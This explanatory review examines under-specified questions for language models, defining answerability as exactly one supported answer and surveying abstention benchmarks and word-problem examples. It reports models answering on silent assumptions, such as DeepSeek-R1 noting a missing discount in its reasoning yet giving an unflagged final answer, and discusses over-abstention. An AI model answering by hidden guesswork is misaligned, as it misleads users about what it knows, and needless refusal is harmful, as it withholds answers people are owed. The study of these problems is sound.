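# Under-specified questions in language models: answerability as exactly one supported answer, and abstention otherwise

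## Questions, contexts and abstention

A question is under-specified for a language model when the material that comes with it does not determine a single answer. Researchers who study such questions want a model to answer when the material does determine one, and otherwise to abstain and say what is wrong. For example, if James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, a model asked how many metres he runs in a week should answer 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. If the question leaves out the length of a sprint, James still runs nine sprints a week, but the total is 450 metres if each sprint is 50 metres long and 900 if it is 100. The model should then say that the length is missing or ask for it, because any figure, including 540, would be a guess.

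The problem comes from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), in which Fan, Li and colleagues adapted a collection of grade-school word problems by deleting a number needed for each solution. The deleted number is a missing premise, meaning information whose absence turns an answerable question into an under-specified one. Abstention means withholding an answer, whether by saying "I don't know", identifying the missing information or asking the user for it. Abstaining on the complete version of the problem is also an error, which researchers call over-abstention.

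### Models, contexts and judges

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and adding it to the text. Nothing in this procedure requires a question to have an answer before the model produces one. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of instructions carried out well, then on people's preferences between replies and, more recently, on tasks such as mathematics in which a program can check the result. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence as typical.

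The context is everything the model receives along with the question, such as a passage to read, the conditions of a word problem or the earlier turns of a conversation. It often contains less information than the person asking realises. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who ask a model medical questions often leave out symptoms, test results or the drugs they already take, but still want a concrete recommendation.

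Some models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought. The final answer can leave out missing information that was noted in the chain. In one of their edited problems, Fan and colleagues asked for the original price of a book that Kyle had bought for $19.50 but left out the discount. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without that training, responded with a request for the discount and an offer to finish the calculation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced a chain of thought that noted the missing discount several times and included 25 per cent as a possible standard rate. Its final answer relied on an assumption the model had made and gave no sign that the discount was missing.

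Models reply in free text, so researchers need a way to decide which replies abstain. Because there are thousands of replies to sort, they usually use another language model as a judge. Fan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the last two paragraphs of each response, together with the correct answer where one existed, and asked it to output 0 if the response stated that the information was insufficient, 1 if it matched the correct answer, and 2 if it did not. The judge in *AbstentionBench* is a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which reads a question and a response and outputs "yes" or "no". It was right 88% of the time on a hand-labelled sample, and its error rate is high enough to make small differences between models hard to interpret.

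Judging a chain of thought is harder than judging a final answer. Fan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the paragraph where a model's chain of thought first expressed doubt that the problem was solvable. Its judgments were unstable, and they ran it three times on each case. Gu and colleagues also used a judge to read chains of thought, and checked its judgments against human annotation.

### How tests came to include questions without an answer

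Early reading-comprehension tests gave a system a passage and a question and guaranteed that the answer was in the passage. The best known was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. By 2018 some systems matched its reference answers word for word more often than people did. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) attributes part of this success to the guarantee. When an answer is certain to be there, a system only has to pick the phrase that looks most closely related to the question, such as a company name when the question asks for a company, and never has to check that the text supports its choice.

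Researchers building other datasets came across questions without an answer and tended to discard them. For NewsQA, crowdworkers wrote questions after seeing only the summary of a news article, so 9.5% had no answer in the full text; the final dataset leaves these out. TriviaQA, which paired trivia questions with web documents, likewise excludes documents that lack the answer. Other researchers produced unanswerable questions automatically, by pairing a question with a different paragraph of the same article or by swapping names and numbers. These were easy to spot, often because the paragraph had little to do with the question or contained nothing of the type the question asked for.

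For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that were "impossible to answer based on the paragraph alone". Each question had to concern things the paragraph mentioned, and the paragraph had to contain something of the right type to be mistaken for the answer. For example, one paragraph on American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales, and later the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the 1937 treaty was called. The paragraph does not name the treaty, but a reader could mistake the Bald Eagle Protection Act for its name.

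On an unanswerable question, a system scored 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. The systems of the time estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when it passed a threshold. The best of them scored 66.3 on F1, a measure out of 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words, while people scored 89.5. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9. On the older SQuAD, where every question had an answer, the same design scored 85.8. For both people and systems, the decoys made up about half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer.

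*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman et al., 2023) calls SQuAD 2.0 the first reading-comprehension dataset to test whether models can deal with unanswerable questions. Later datasets obtained such questions in other ways. Natural Questions uses real Google search queries, about a third of which cannot be answered from the supplied article. MuSiQue uses questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and some are unanswerable because paragraphs were deliberately removed.

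Slobodkin and colleagues tested newer language models on all three, and their results suggest that a model may answer a question even when it has picked up signs that the question is unanswerable. They scored how well the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 identified unanswerable questions using F1, which here balances missed cases against false alarms. With an ordinary prompt, it scored 37.3 on SQuAD 2.0 and 5.7 on Natural Questions. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable and said what to do in that case, the scores rose to 91.5 and 85.6. Much of the failure seems to have come from how the model was prompted, since the passages and questions had not changed.

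People have the same advantage when an experimenter tells them what to expect. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers examples of answerable and unanswerable questions and asked them to mark new ones as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". The 83 participants who passed the attention check did better than chance on the unanswerable questions, with a posterior probability of 96%, and were more accurate on the answerable ones. They spent about the same time on each kind. The study was exploratory and used only 24 questions, so it supports the modest claim that ordinary readers can tell the two kinds apart when they know to look for the difference.

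### Reasons for not answering

SQuAD 2.0 treated all its unanswerable questions alike. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) objects to this because different causes may call for different responses. Legal experts reviewed 573 questions that a privacy policy had left unanswered. Among the relevant questions, 32% were vague or ambiguous. Among those both relevant and well formed, 95.7% asked for information that one could reasonably expect a privacy policy to contain but that the policy omitted. A better question would help in the vague cases, but not where the policy was incomplete.

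Real users' questions can be unanswerable for other reasons too. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) classifies 800 unanswerable questions in six languages. Some lacked an answer only because the search step had fetched the wrong article, some were so badly worded that a reader could only guess the intent, and some rested on a false assumption. The literature on abstention covers at least seven reasons for not answering, including those that lie in the model or in the request itself.

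| Reason for not answering | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The context is insufficient | How far does James run, when the problem omits the length of a sprint? | The length |
| The question is ambiguous | "When did the war end?", after a passage about two wars | Saying which war |
| A premise is false | "In what year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" | Correcting the premise: his prize was in physics |
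| Nobody knows | How many people were alive on the day Socrates died? | New evidence, if any survives |
| The matter is subjective | Is Bach better than Mozart? | A standard of comparison, or a particular person's taste |
| The model does not know | Who won a match played after its training ended? | Looking it up |
| The request is unsafe | How does one make a nerve agent? | Nothing: an answer exists, and the objection is to giving it |

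The boundaries between these categories are less firm than the table suggests. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their test questions under six headings that largely match its rows, though they leave out safety and add a heading for questions about recent events. They warn that the headings overlap. To tell an insufficient context from a question nobody can answer, they ask whether further details would help. Anyone could work out James's total if told the length of a sprint, but no further description of ancient Greece would yield a head count. They also distinguish a context that lacks information from a question that is itself incomplete, which leaves the user's intent unclear. This distinction is harder to make when context and question arrive in one short message, as the dog owner's did.

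*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), groups the reasons for abstaining by whether they lie in the query, the model's knowledge, or human values. It defines the decision to abstain using three quantities between 0 and 1. For an input x and a possible response y, a(x) is the degree to which the input can be answered, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the response, and h measures how well the input, or the input together with the response, accords with human values. If any of these is 0, the system abstains completely. Values in between can lead to partial abstention, such as an answer with a reservation, and the designer decides how to combine the three quantities.

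The notation separates two things that people both call "not knowing". Answerability, a(x), depends only on the input, while c(x, y) also depends on the model and its output. A better model may raise c, but the sprint problem without its length remains unanswerable. Research on models' self-knowledge concerns c. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, a well-known dataset for this research. Its 1,032 unanswerable questions come without passages. They were collected from websites such as Quora and kept only if three analysts agreed that they had no answer.

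Under-specification depends on what the context settles, which may be more or less than what the model knows. One passage in SQuAD 2.0 reports a 2011 conclusion that a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death. The accompanying question is who discovered *Y. pestis*, but the answer is not in the passage. Alexandre Yersin identified the bacterium in 1894, and a language model may well produce his name. That correct answer scores zero under SQuAD 2.0's rules, which is sensible for a reading test but rather odd when a user wants to know the answer. How much general knowledge should count as part of the context is a separate dispute.

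A question can also be answerable when a model cannot answer it. If a hard competition problem states every condition its solution needs, the context fixes the answer whether or not a given model can find it. A model that cannot find it should say so, but the question remains answerable. Gu and colleagues define answerability by the number of answers the context supports, without reference to the model. A question is answerable if the context supports exactly one answer and under-specified if it supports any other number.

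## Defining answerability by counting supported answers

The definition Gu and colleagues use builds on a narrower one that Fan and colleagues published in April 2025 for problems with a piece of information deleted. The narrower definition starts with a question Q and a set of premises P = {P₁, …, Pₙ}, the statements the problem gives as true. In the sprint problem, P has three members: James runs three sprints each time he trains, he trains three times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres long. Q is how many metres he runs in a week.

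A function F takes the premises and the question and returns a set of answers:

F(P, Q) = {A : P ⊢ A, and A is an answer resolving Q}

P ⊢ A means that P entails A, so A must be true whenever every premise in P is true. An answer belongs to the set only if the premises entail it and it resolves the question. The premises entail that James runs more than 100 metres a week, but that does not resolve a question about how many metres he runs. "300 metres" would resolve the question, but the premises do not entail it. Only "540 metres" meets both conditions. The number of answers in the set is written |F(P, Q)|, so here |F(P, Q)| = 1.

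Now take one premise away. Fan and colleagues write the smaller set as P′ = P \ {Pᵢ}, where the backslash means "without". The edited problem (P′, Q) is a missing-premise problem if and only if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1.

The sprint problem is under-specified without the 60-metre distance. Fan and colleagues call the removed premise essential because the problem has a unique answer only with that premise.

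This definition classifies an edited problem by comparing it with its original. That works for 640 of the 990 questions in their own test sets, which they made from complete problems. The other 350 have no original. Fifty of these are formulas with unassigned variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" The other 300 join the text of one word problem to the question from another, so that a story about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. One could invent an original for the formula by adding the premise a + b = 3, but the choice would be arbitrary, and readers can see without it that the formula has no definite value.

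### From edited problems to any question

The definition Gu and colleagues gave in May 2026 does not require an original. An input is a pair x = (q, c), where q is the question and c is the context. The answer space 𝒴 is the set of possible answers, and ⊥ stands for abstention. Here, F(c, q) is the set of answers to q that c supports. The question is answerable if and only if |F(c, q)| = 1. Otherwise it is under-specified, and the model should output ⊥.

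If the context c is the reduced set of premises P′, the condition |F(c, q)| ≠ 1 is the second half of Fan and colleagues' definition. Every missing-premise problem is therefore under-specified, but an under-specified question may never have had a complete version. This matters for questions from real users, who rarely have a complete version to start from. For example, the question from the dog owner who forgot to mention the dog's weight was under-specified from the start.

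Gu and colleagues also replace entailment with the looser word "supported", and they give no rule for deciding when a context supports an answer. This broadens the definition, since c can be a passage, a conversation or a list of symptoms as well as a set of numerical conditions. It also makes the definition less precise, because two careful readers can disagree about whether a paragraph of history supports an answer, while they have much less room to disagree about entailment between formal statements.

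A very small example shows both how the count works and why strict entailment may be too strict. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, a set of tests of whether models can ask for the right missing information, use the problem "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?" They write x₀ for the eggs she had, x₁ for the eggs she ate and y for the eggs she has now. The problem then becomes

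y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1.

If the context adds that Janet had 12 eggs, then y = 12 − 1 = 11, and F(c, q) contains only 11. If it gives no number, y could be 0, 11 or 29, depending on whether she started with 1, 12 or 30 eggs. The context then supports either none of these numbers or all of them, depending on how one reads "supported", but neither reading gives a count of one. Li and colleagues use a slightly different definition that gives the same result. They call a problem underspecified when nobody can infer the value of the target variable, here y, from the information given.

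The equation y = x₀ − x₁ assumes that nothing else happened to the eggs, which the sentence doesn't state. Janet might have dropped an egg on the way to the kitchen, or bought six more after breakfast. Under strict entailment from the sentence alone, even the version with 12 eggs would have no answer, and neither would most of the word problems that Fan and colleagues treat as complete. They must therefore be counting some unstated assumptions as premises, so in practice their definition is closer to "supported" than its notation suggests.

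### Answers and wordings

Suppose Janet has two eggs and eats one. "0.5", "one half", "50%" and "2/4" all give the same correct answer for the share she has left, so F includes them as a single answer. If F included each wording separately, no question would be answerable, because people can word any answer in more than one way.

Two answers should therefore count as separate only if they differ in substance. Formally, this means defining an equivalence relation on expressions, grouping equivalent expressions and counting the groups. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues spell out this step. They leave it to the judge model when they score replies to complete problems.

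Whether two expressions count as the same answer depends on the question. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" are the same answer when the question is who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, but different answers when it is what name the publisher printed on the cover. Similarly, 0.33 may be as good as one third for splitting a restaurant bill, but it is a different answer in an algebra exam.

Answers that vary in precision cause more trouble. If Janet has 11 eggs left, then "more than ten" and "an odd number" are also true. These are not rewordings of "11", because both would also be true if she had 13. But the context entails them, so if each counted as resolving the question, an ordinary problem would have several answers and the definition would class it as under-specified. To avoid this, the answers in the answer space must be mutually exclusive, such as the whole numbers for "how many?" or yes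 and no for a yes-or-no question. At most one can then be true, and counting the supported answers shows whether the context settles which. In Fan and colleagues' definition, only the phrase "an answer resolving Q" could imply this requirement, and they do not elaborate on it.

Whether a question is answerable can depend on whether the answer space 𝒴 includes formulas. Even when the context gives no starting number, it implies that Janet now has x₀ − 1 eggs. If 𝒴 includes formulas, the question therefore has exactly one supported answer and is answerable. Fan and colleagues rule this out for the questions they made without complete originals. They tell the judge that a "number or formula with variables" is an answer, so a model that replies "x₀ − 1" has failed to abstain. Gu and colleagues give their judge the same instruction for under-specified questions. This is reasonable when a user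 wants a number, since the formula only repeats the problem in symbols. In an algebra lesson, though, the task may be to express one quantity in terms of another, and the formula would then be the answer wanted. It is also less clear how the judge should treat the reply "x₀ − 1, so I need to know how many she started with", which contains a formula but also identifies what is missing.

The abstention symbol ⊥ has to stay outside the answer space for a similar reason. If "there is not enough information" were a possible answer, it would be the single correct answer to every under-specified question, and all of those questions would become answerable. A multiple-choice test can still list "not enough information" as an option, but choosing it counts as abstaining because it does not give the number of eggs Janet has.

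### Essential and redundant premises

Deleting information does not always make a question under-specified. If Janet had 12 brown eggs and ate one, she has 11 left whether or not the question mentions their colour. A premise is redundant if the question has the same single answer without it.

A premise can also be redundant because another premise gives the same information. Suppose that Janet had 12 eggs, that her eggs exactly filled two boxes of six, and that she ate one. Either of the first two premises is enough to tell a reader that she started with 12. Neither is essential by the definition, but the question becomes under-specified if both are removed. Whether a premise is essential therefore depends on which others remain, and checking premises one at a time will miss pairs like this.

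Deleting a condition may leave a question answerable, so anyone who makes under-specified questions this way has to check the results. Fan and colleagues randomly deleted one numerical condition from grade-school problems that had two or three. Human reviewers then discarded the problems that a reader could still solve, which left 582. The researchers could not easily write a filtering rule for competition-level problems, so they read through 500 and picked 58 from which they could remove a necessary premise.

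One of those 58 illustrates the work involved. A school has 360 pupils, of whom 15 take calculus, physics and chemistry, and 15 take none of the three. Calculus has 180 pupils, and twice as many pupils take chemistry as physics. There are 75 pupils who take both calculus and chemistry, 75 who take both physics and chemistry, and 30 who take both physics and calculus. How many take physics?

Let p be the number who take physics, so that 2p take chemistry. Since 15 pupils take none of the subjects, 345 take at least one. Adding the three subjects together counts pupils with two subjects twice, so one subtracts the overlaps. That removes the pupils with all three subjects once too often, so one adds them back:

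180 + p + 2p − 75 − 75 − 30 + 15 = 345

This simplifies to 3p + 15 = 345, so p = 110. The problem needs all eight of its conditions. For example, without the number of pupils who study all three subjects, t, the equation becomes 3p + t = 345. There could then be 115 physics pupils if t is 0, 110 if t is 15 or 105 if t is 30, all consistent with the other seven conditions. The wording gives little hint that a condition is missing, so a reader has to set up the equation to find out.

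### Coarser questions

Missing information matters only if the answer depends on it. If Janet had fewer than four eggs and ate one, she started with one, two or three and now has none, one or two. The question "How many eggs does she have now?" therefore has three supported answers, but "Does she have fewer than five?" has only one, which is yes.

| Context | Question | Answers still open | Verdict |
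|---|---|---|---|
| She had 12 eggs and ate one | How many does she have now? | 11 | Answerable |
| She had fewer than 4 and ate one | How many does she have now? | 0, 1 or 2 | Under-specified |
| She had fewer than 4 and ate one | Does she now have fewer than 5? | Yes | Answerable |
| She had some and ate one | How many does she have now? | 0, 1, 2 and so on | Under-specified |
| She had some and ate one | Does she have fewer than before? | Yes | Answerable |
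| She had 12 eggs and ate one | How many of the remaining eggs are brown? | Anything from 0 to 11 | Under-specified |

F takes two arguments because a context is sufficient or insufficient only for a particular question. In an example from Gu and colleagues, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, eats two slices herself, and the question asked is how many slices are left. The answer would be 3 if the pizza had 12 slices and 8 if it had 24, so the question is under-specified. The same context is sufficient for finding what fraction of the pizza she gave away, which is 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12.

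A model that detects a missing number therefore still has to work out whether the answer depends on it. Suppose the dog owner, whose vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, adds only that the dog weighs less than 10 kilograms. This is not enough to calculate the exact dose. But if the owner asks whether 60 milligrams would be too much, the context supports only one answer, yes, because the dose must be below 50 milligrams. A model that refused to answer without the exact weight would be over-abstaining, and the refusal could do harm.

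### Well-posed problems

Fan and colleagues call questions with a missing premise "ill-posed". The word comes from mathematics, where Jacques Hadamard introduced a standard for problems that physicists and engineers write as equations. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Well-posed problem* gives three conditions for finding a solution from data. A solution must exist for any data in the set under consideration, and it must be unique. It must also be stable, meaning that one can keep the change in the solution as small as one likes by keeping the change in the data small enough. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

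Existence and uniqueness together mean that a problem has exactly one solution, so counting supported answers comes close to checking these two conditions. Hadamard's standard, however, covers a whole family of data. "Subtract one from the number of eggs" is well-posed in his sense because every starting number from one upwards gives exactly one result. Janet's case is this well-posed problem with its starting number left out, so "ill-posed" describes it more loosely than it describes an equation with two solutions.

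The comparison is more useful for thinking about the answer space. Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, notes that mathematicians can often force existence and uniqueness by enlarging or reducing the set of things that count as solutions. The equation x² = 9 has two solutions, 3 and −3, but only one if x is the length of a square's side. Similarly, Janet's question had no answer when only numbers counted, but it had one once formulas were allowed. Calling a question answerable therefore assumes a view of what could count as an answer.

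Counting answers has no equivalent of Hadamard's stability condition. Almasy's example of electrical impedance tomography shows the problem this can cause. Engineers attach electrodes to the surface of an object, such as a human chest, and use the currents and voltages measured there to compute an image of how well each part of the inside conducts electricity. Small measurement errors can produce large errors in the image. Even if exactly one image fits the error-free values, the image computed from real measurements may be badly wrong.

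The definition of answerability should not also require stability, meaning that small changes in the data leave the answer unchanged. Suppose an airline accepts suitcases of up to 23 kilograms. A suitcase of exactly 23 kilograms is allowed but one of 23.01 is not, so an arbitrarily small change in weight can change the answer. Most yes-or-no questions about a measured quantity have a threshold like this, and people answer them every day.

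A better remedy is to include the measurement error in the context. If the scale is accurate only to half a kilogram, a reading of 23 means that the case weighs between 22.5 and 23.5. Given that range, "yes" and "no" both remain possible, so the question is under-specified by the ordinary count. The same remedy works for chaotic systems. Park explains in *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory* (2026) that in these systems, differences in the starting state too small to observe can grow into large ones. A question about the system's state far in the future is answerable if the context gives the exact starting state, because that state fixes a single future. If the context gives only a measured starting state, the question has no single supported answer, because the measurement covers a range of states with very different futures.

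## Zero answers and several answers

A question without exactly one supported answer may have none or several. When the egg problem leaves out the starting number, one reader may say the context supports no number, because none follows from it. Another may say it supports every number, because it rules none out. Both will call the question under-specified. They will also agree on whether any other question is under-specified, provided its possible answers meet two conditions.

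### Entailed and compatible answers

The first reader counts an answer as supported if it must be true whenever the context is true. These are the entailed answers, E(c, q). The second counts any answer that could be true together with the context. These are the compatible answers, K(c, q). With 𝒴 for the answer space and ⊢ for entailment, as before,

E(c, q) = {A in 𝒴 : c ⊢ A}

K(c, q) = {A in 𝒴 : c does not entail that A is false}

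The two conditions are that no two answers in 𝒴 can both be true, which was already required for counting them, and that one of them must be true. The whole numbers meet both conditions for the question "How many eggs does Janet have now?" because she has some number of eggs, even if it is zero.

We can compare E and K by considering every situation in which the whole context is true. Exactly one answer is true in each situation. An answer is compatible if it is true in at least one situation and entailed if it is true in all of them.

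Suppose first that the context is consistent, so the list is not empty. If the same answer is true in every situation, it is the only compatible answer and the only entailed one, so E and K have one member each. If different answers are true in different situations, each of those answers is compatible, so K has at least two members. E is empty in this case, because each answer is false in a situation where a different answer is true.

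If the context contradicts itself, no situation makes all of it true, so the list of situations is empty. No answer is true in a listed situation, so K is empty. E contains the whole answer space, because when no situations are listed, every answer is trivially true in all of them.

| Context | Example | Compatible answers (K) | Entailed answers (E) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, leaves one answer open | Janet had 12 eggs and ate one | 11 | 11 | Answerable |
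| Consistent, leaves several open | Janet had 10 or 12 eggs and ate one | 9 and 11 | None | Under-specified |
| Contradictory | Janet had 12 eggs, Janet had 10 eggs, and she ate one | None | Every whole number | Under-specified |

By ordinary arithmetic, the contradictory context entails that Janet has 29 eggs. If her starting number was both 12 and 10, then 12 = 10. Subtracting 10 from both sides gives 2 = 0, and halving gives 1 = 0. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 = 0, and adding 11 gives 29 = 11. Janet has 12 − 1 = 11 eggs, so she has 29. Similar steps lead to any other number. In classical logic, any contradiction entails every statement. Some logicians reject this rule, and in their systems E might contain only 9 and 11, which is still more than one answer.

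The same questions are therefore answerable under both readings, but an unanswerable question that has zero supported answers under one reading has several under the other. This assumes that the question has at least two possible answers, without which there would be little point in asking it. So "no supported answers" can mean that the context leaves the question open, if supported answers are those the context entails, or that the context contradicts itself, if they are those compatible with the context.

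### Removing a premise

Fan and colleagues define their function F by entailment, which settles how many supported answers their missing-premise problems have. Suppose that P′, the full set of premises P without one of them, entails an answer A. Then A is true in every situation where all the premises in P′ are true. Any situation where all of P is true is among these, since P consists of P′ and one premise more. So P entails A too, and

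F(P′, Q) ⊆ F(P, Q).

Removing a premise can take away an entailed answer but can never add one. The complete problem has exactly one entailed answer, so the edited problem has one or none. The definition excludes edited problems with exactly one answer, so every missing-premise problem has zero supported answers. Fan and colleagues' condition, |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1, therefore covers the same problems as |F(P′, Q)| = 0 would.

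Removing a premise has the opposite effect on compatible answers. The remaining premises are true in more situations, so every compatible answer stays compatible and others may become compatible. When the problem gives the length of a sprint, 540 metres is the only compatible answer for James's weekly distance. Without that length, 450 and 900 metres are also compatible.

It also follows that deleting a premise from a consistent problem cannot create a contradiction, which requires adding or changing a premise. The definition of a missing-premise problem therefore excludes contradictory problems, while the general condition |F(c, q)| ≠ 1 includes them. Fan and colleagues say they introduce "logical inconsistencies" when they join the text of one word problem to the question from another, but a story about Paco's cookies that ends by asking how many pencils "she" has contains no contradiction.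 The number of pencils is open, so K has many members and E has none.

The proof depends on strict entailment, which ordinary readers don't stick to. If Janet had 12 eggs, ate one and dropped a few, a reader cannot tell how many are left. Without the statement about dropping, the same reader will make the usual assumption that nothing else happened and answer 11, so removing a premise has added an answer. Deleting only the number from an event usually leaves the story incomplete, but deleting the whole event may leave a complete story with a different answer.

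### Incomplete databases and partitions

In *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (1984), Tomasz Imieliński and Witold Lipski treat a table with missing entries as representing all the complete tables it could be. An answer to a query is certain if all of those tables give it, and possible if at least one does. Suppose a table of egg stocks lists 12 for Janet and has a blank for Bill. If someone asks who has more than ten eggs, Janet is a certain answer and Bill is only a possible one.

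Counting fails for this query because Janet and Bill can both be correct answers. Only Janet is certain, and the table does not settle whether Bill also has more than ten eggs. A better test is whether the set of certain answers is the same as the set of possible answers. Here they differ, because Bill is only a possible answer. If the table gave Bill 4 eggs, both sets would contain only Janet. If it gave Janet 5 and Bill 4, both sets would be empty and the complete answer would be "nobody". For questions that meet the two conditions, this test gives the same verdicts as counting, since E and K are then the same only when each has one member.

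*Studies on the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984), the joint dissertation of the linguists Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, provides a way to make counting work for such questions too. In their theory, a question sorts all possible situations into groups by their complete true answer. The groups form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover every situation. "Who has more than ten eggs?", asked about Janet and Bill, has four groups: both, only Janet, only Bill, and neither. If these complete answers make up the answer space, exactly one of them is true in any situation.

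A context settles the question if all the situations in which it is true fall in one group. An answer is compatible if its group includes at least one of these situations, and entailed if its group includes all of them. A contradictory context is true in no situation, and the empty set overlaps with no group but lies inside every group, so no answer is compatible and every answer is entailed, as in the table above. The theory also allows partial answers, such as "Bill doesn't", which eliminates two of the four groups and leaves "only Janet" and "neither".

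### False presuppositions

Some questions violate the condition that one of the possible answers must be true. Suppose a passage states that Einstein won only one Nobel Prize, in physics, and the question asks what year he won the chemistry prize. The passage rules out every year, so K is empty. Because the passage is also consistent, it entails no year, so E is empty too. Both readings now give zero, which was impossible in the three cases above.

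The question presupposes that Einstein won the chemistry prize in some year. Adding this presupposition to the context restores the condition, but it contradicts the passage, so E then contains every year. The question is under-specified with or without the addition.

The two readings can give different results when the context does not establish whether the question's presupposition is true. Suppose the context establishes only that if Janet sold any eggs this week, she sold them on Friday, and the question is on which day she sold her eggs. No other day is possible, so K contains only Friday. But she may have sold none, so E is empty. The question is answerable if one counts compatible answers and under-specified if one counts entailed answers. Entailment seems the safer choice here, because the reply "Friday" would imply a sale that may never have happened. A model could reply "on Friday,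 if she sold any" instead. If the person asking already knows that she sold some, adding that to the context makes Friday the single answer on both readings.

### Contradictions in word problems

*VC Search* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared missing and contradictory information using a collection called PMC ("Problems with Missing and Contradictory conditions"). It contains 2,914 problems with something missing and 2,113 with a contradiction, based on four existing sets of school word problems. A language model broke each original problem into variables and constraints. It then replaced a number with a vague word such as "some" to make the missing version, and added a conflicting constraint to make the contradictory version. Two different language models then looked for a solution, and if either found one, the problem went back for revision.

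In one of the originals, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. (Tian and colleagues print 14 as the expected answer, apparently by mistake.) In the version with missing information, she eats "some" for breakfast. In the contradictory version, she gives 10 eggs to a neighbour, although only 9 are left.

Janet's problem is contradictory only if the reader adds that nobody can sell a negative number of eggs and that she had none left over from the day before. The calculation alone gives 16 − 3 − 4 − 10 = −1 eggs and earnings of −$2. In another problem, the stated numbers conflict more directly. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and repairs increase its value by 150%, to $200,000, but the problem then gives its market value after the repairs as $100,000.

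Tian and colleagues tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, after telling them that some problems might be defective. The models usually detected contradictions less often than missing information. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B rejected 72% of the incomplete problems but only 38% of the contradictory ones when it reasoned step by step. Tian and colleagues write that all methods did worse on contradictions, but 4 of their 20 combinations of model and method did slightly better on them, all with rejection rates of 30% or less. Two of the four involved a DeepSeek model that tended to fill in missing values with a default such as 0.

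The general pattern is likely because a model can get a number out of a contradictory problem by overlooking one of its statements, but has to make a number up when the problem is incomplete.

To catch more of these problems, Tian and colleagues used an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of formal constraints. The hard part is translating a word problem into constraints. In their method, VCSearch, a language model drafts the constraints and then revises them one variable at a time. For each variable, the model proposes better constraints, the solver tries the old and new versions, and the model chooses between them. Tian and colleagues instruct the model to add real-world knowledge, such as the fact that the number of items cannot be negative, which the duck problem needs. If the final version has no valid solution, the system rejects the problem.

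With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, VCSearch rejected 57% of contradictory problems and 93% of incomplete ones. It translated and solved 78% of complete problems correctly, compared with 62% when the model wrote all the constraints in one go. Without the first draft, the system rejected 90% of the defective problems but solved only 23% of the complete ones. VCSearch is slow, and it rejects problems that are hard to express as formal constraints, even if they have good answers.

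In principle, a solver can tell the three rows of the table apart in two runs. The first run looks for values that satisfy the constraints. If there are none, the context is contradictory. If it finds values that give the answer 11, this shows only that K is not empty, so the second run adds the constraint that the answer is not 11. If the constraints can no longer be satisfied, 11 is the only answer; otherwise, at least two answers are compatible and the question is under-specified.

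### Hidden contradictions and impossible puzzles

Contradictions can be much harder to find than the one about Janet's ducks. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called UnsolvableQA, whose test set has 441 unsolvable and 458 solvable problems. For the mathematical part, they took problems that a DeepSeek reasoning model could solve from the AIME, an American competition for secondary-school pupils. The same model then planned a contradiction by adding a conflicting condition or by changing a step of the solution so that it broke a law of mathematics, and a model then wrote a new problem based on the plan. DeepSeek-R1 tried to find the contradiction unaided. If it failed, the researchers showed it the plan and asked again, and they kept only problems that it then judged unsolvable. They also checked the test set by hand.

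In one altered problem, N is the greatest four-digit number for which changing any single digit to 1 gives a multiple of 7. The task is to find Q + R, where Q and R are the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1000. The digit condition gives N = 5694, so Q = 5, R = 694 and Q + R = 699. But the problem also includes the condition that N and Q + R leave the same remainder on division by 7, which is false because 5694 leaves 3 and 699 leaves 6. Someone who works out N from the digit condition can reach 699 without noticing the contradiction unless they also check the extra condition.

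A model could be good at solving such problems but poor at finding contradictions in them. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 95% of the solvable AIME problems but recognised only 21% of the altered ones as unsolvable. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 85% and recognised 40%. Both models did far better on unsolvable puzzles, where Gemini recognised at least 90% of every type and DeepSeek at least 77%. The comparison is limited because there were only 47 altered AIME problems, and a language model had written them.

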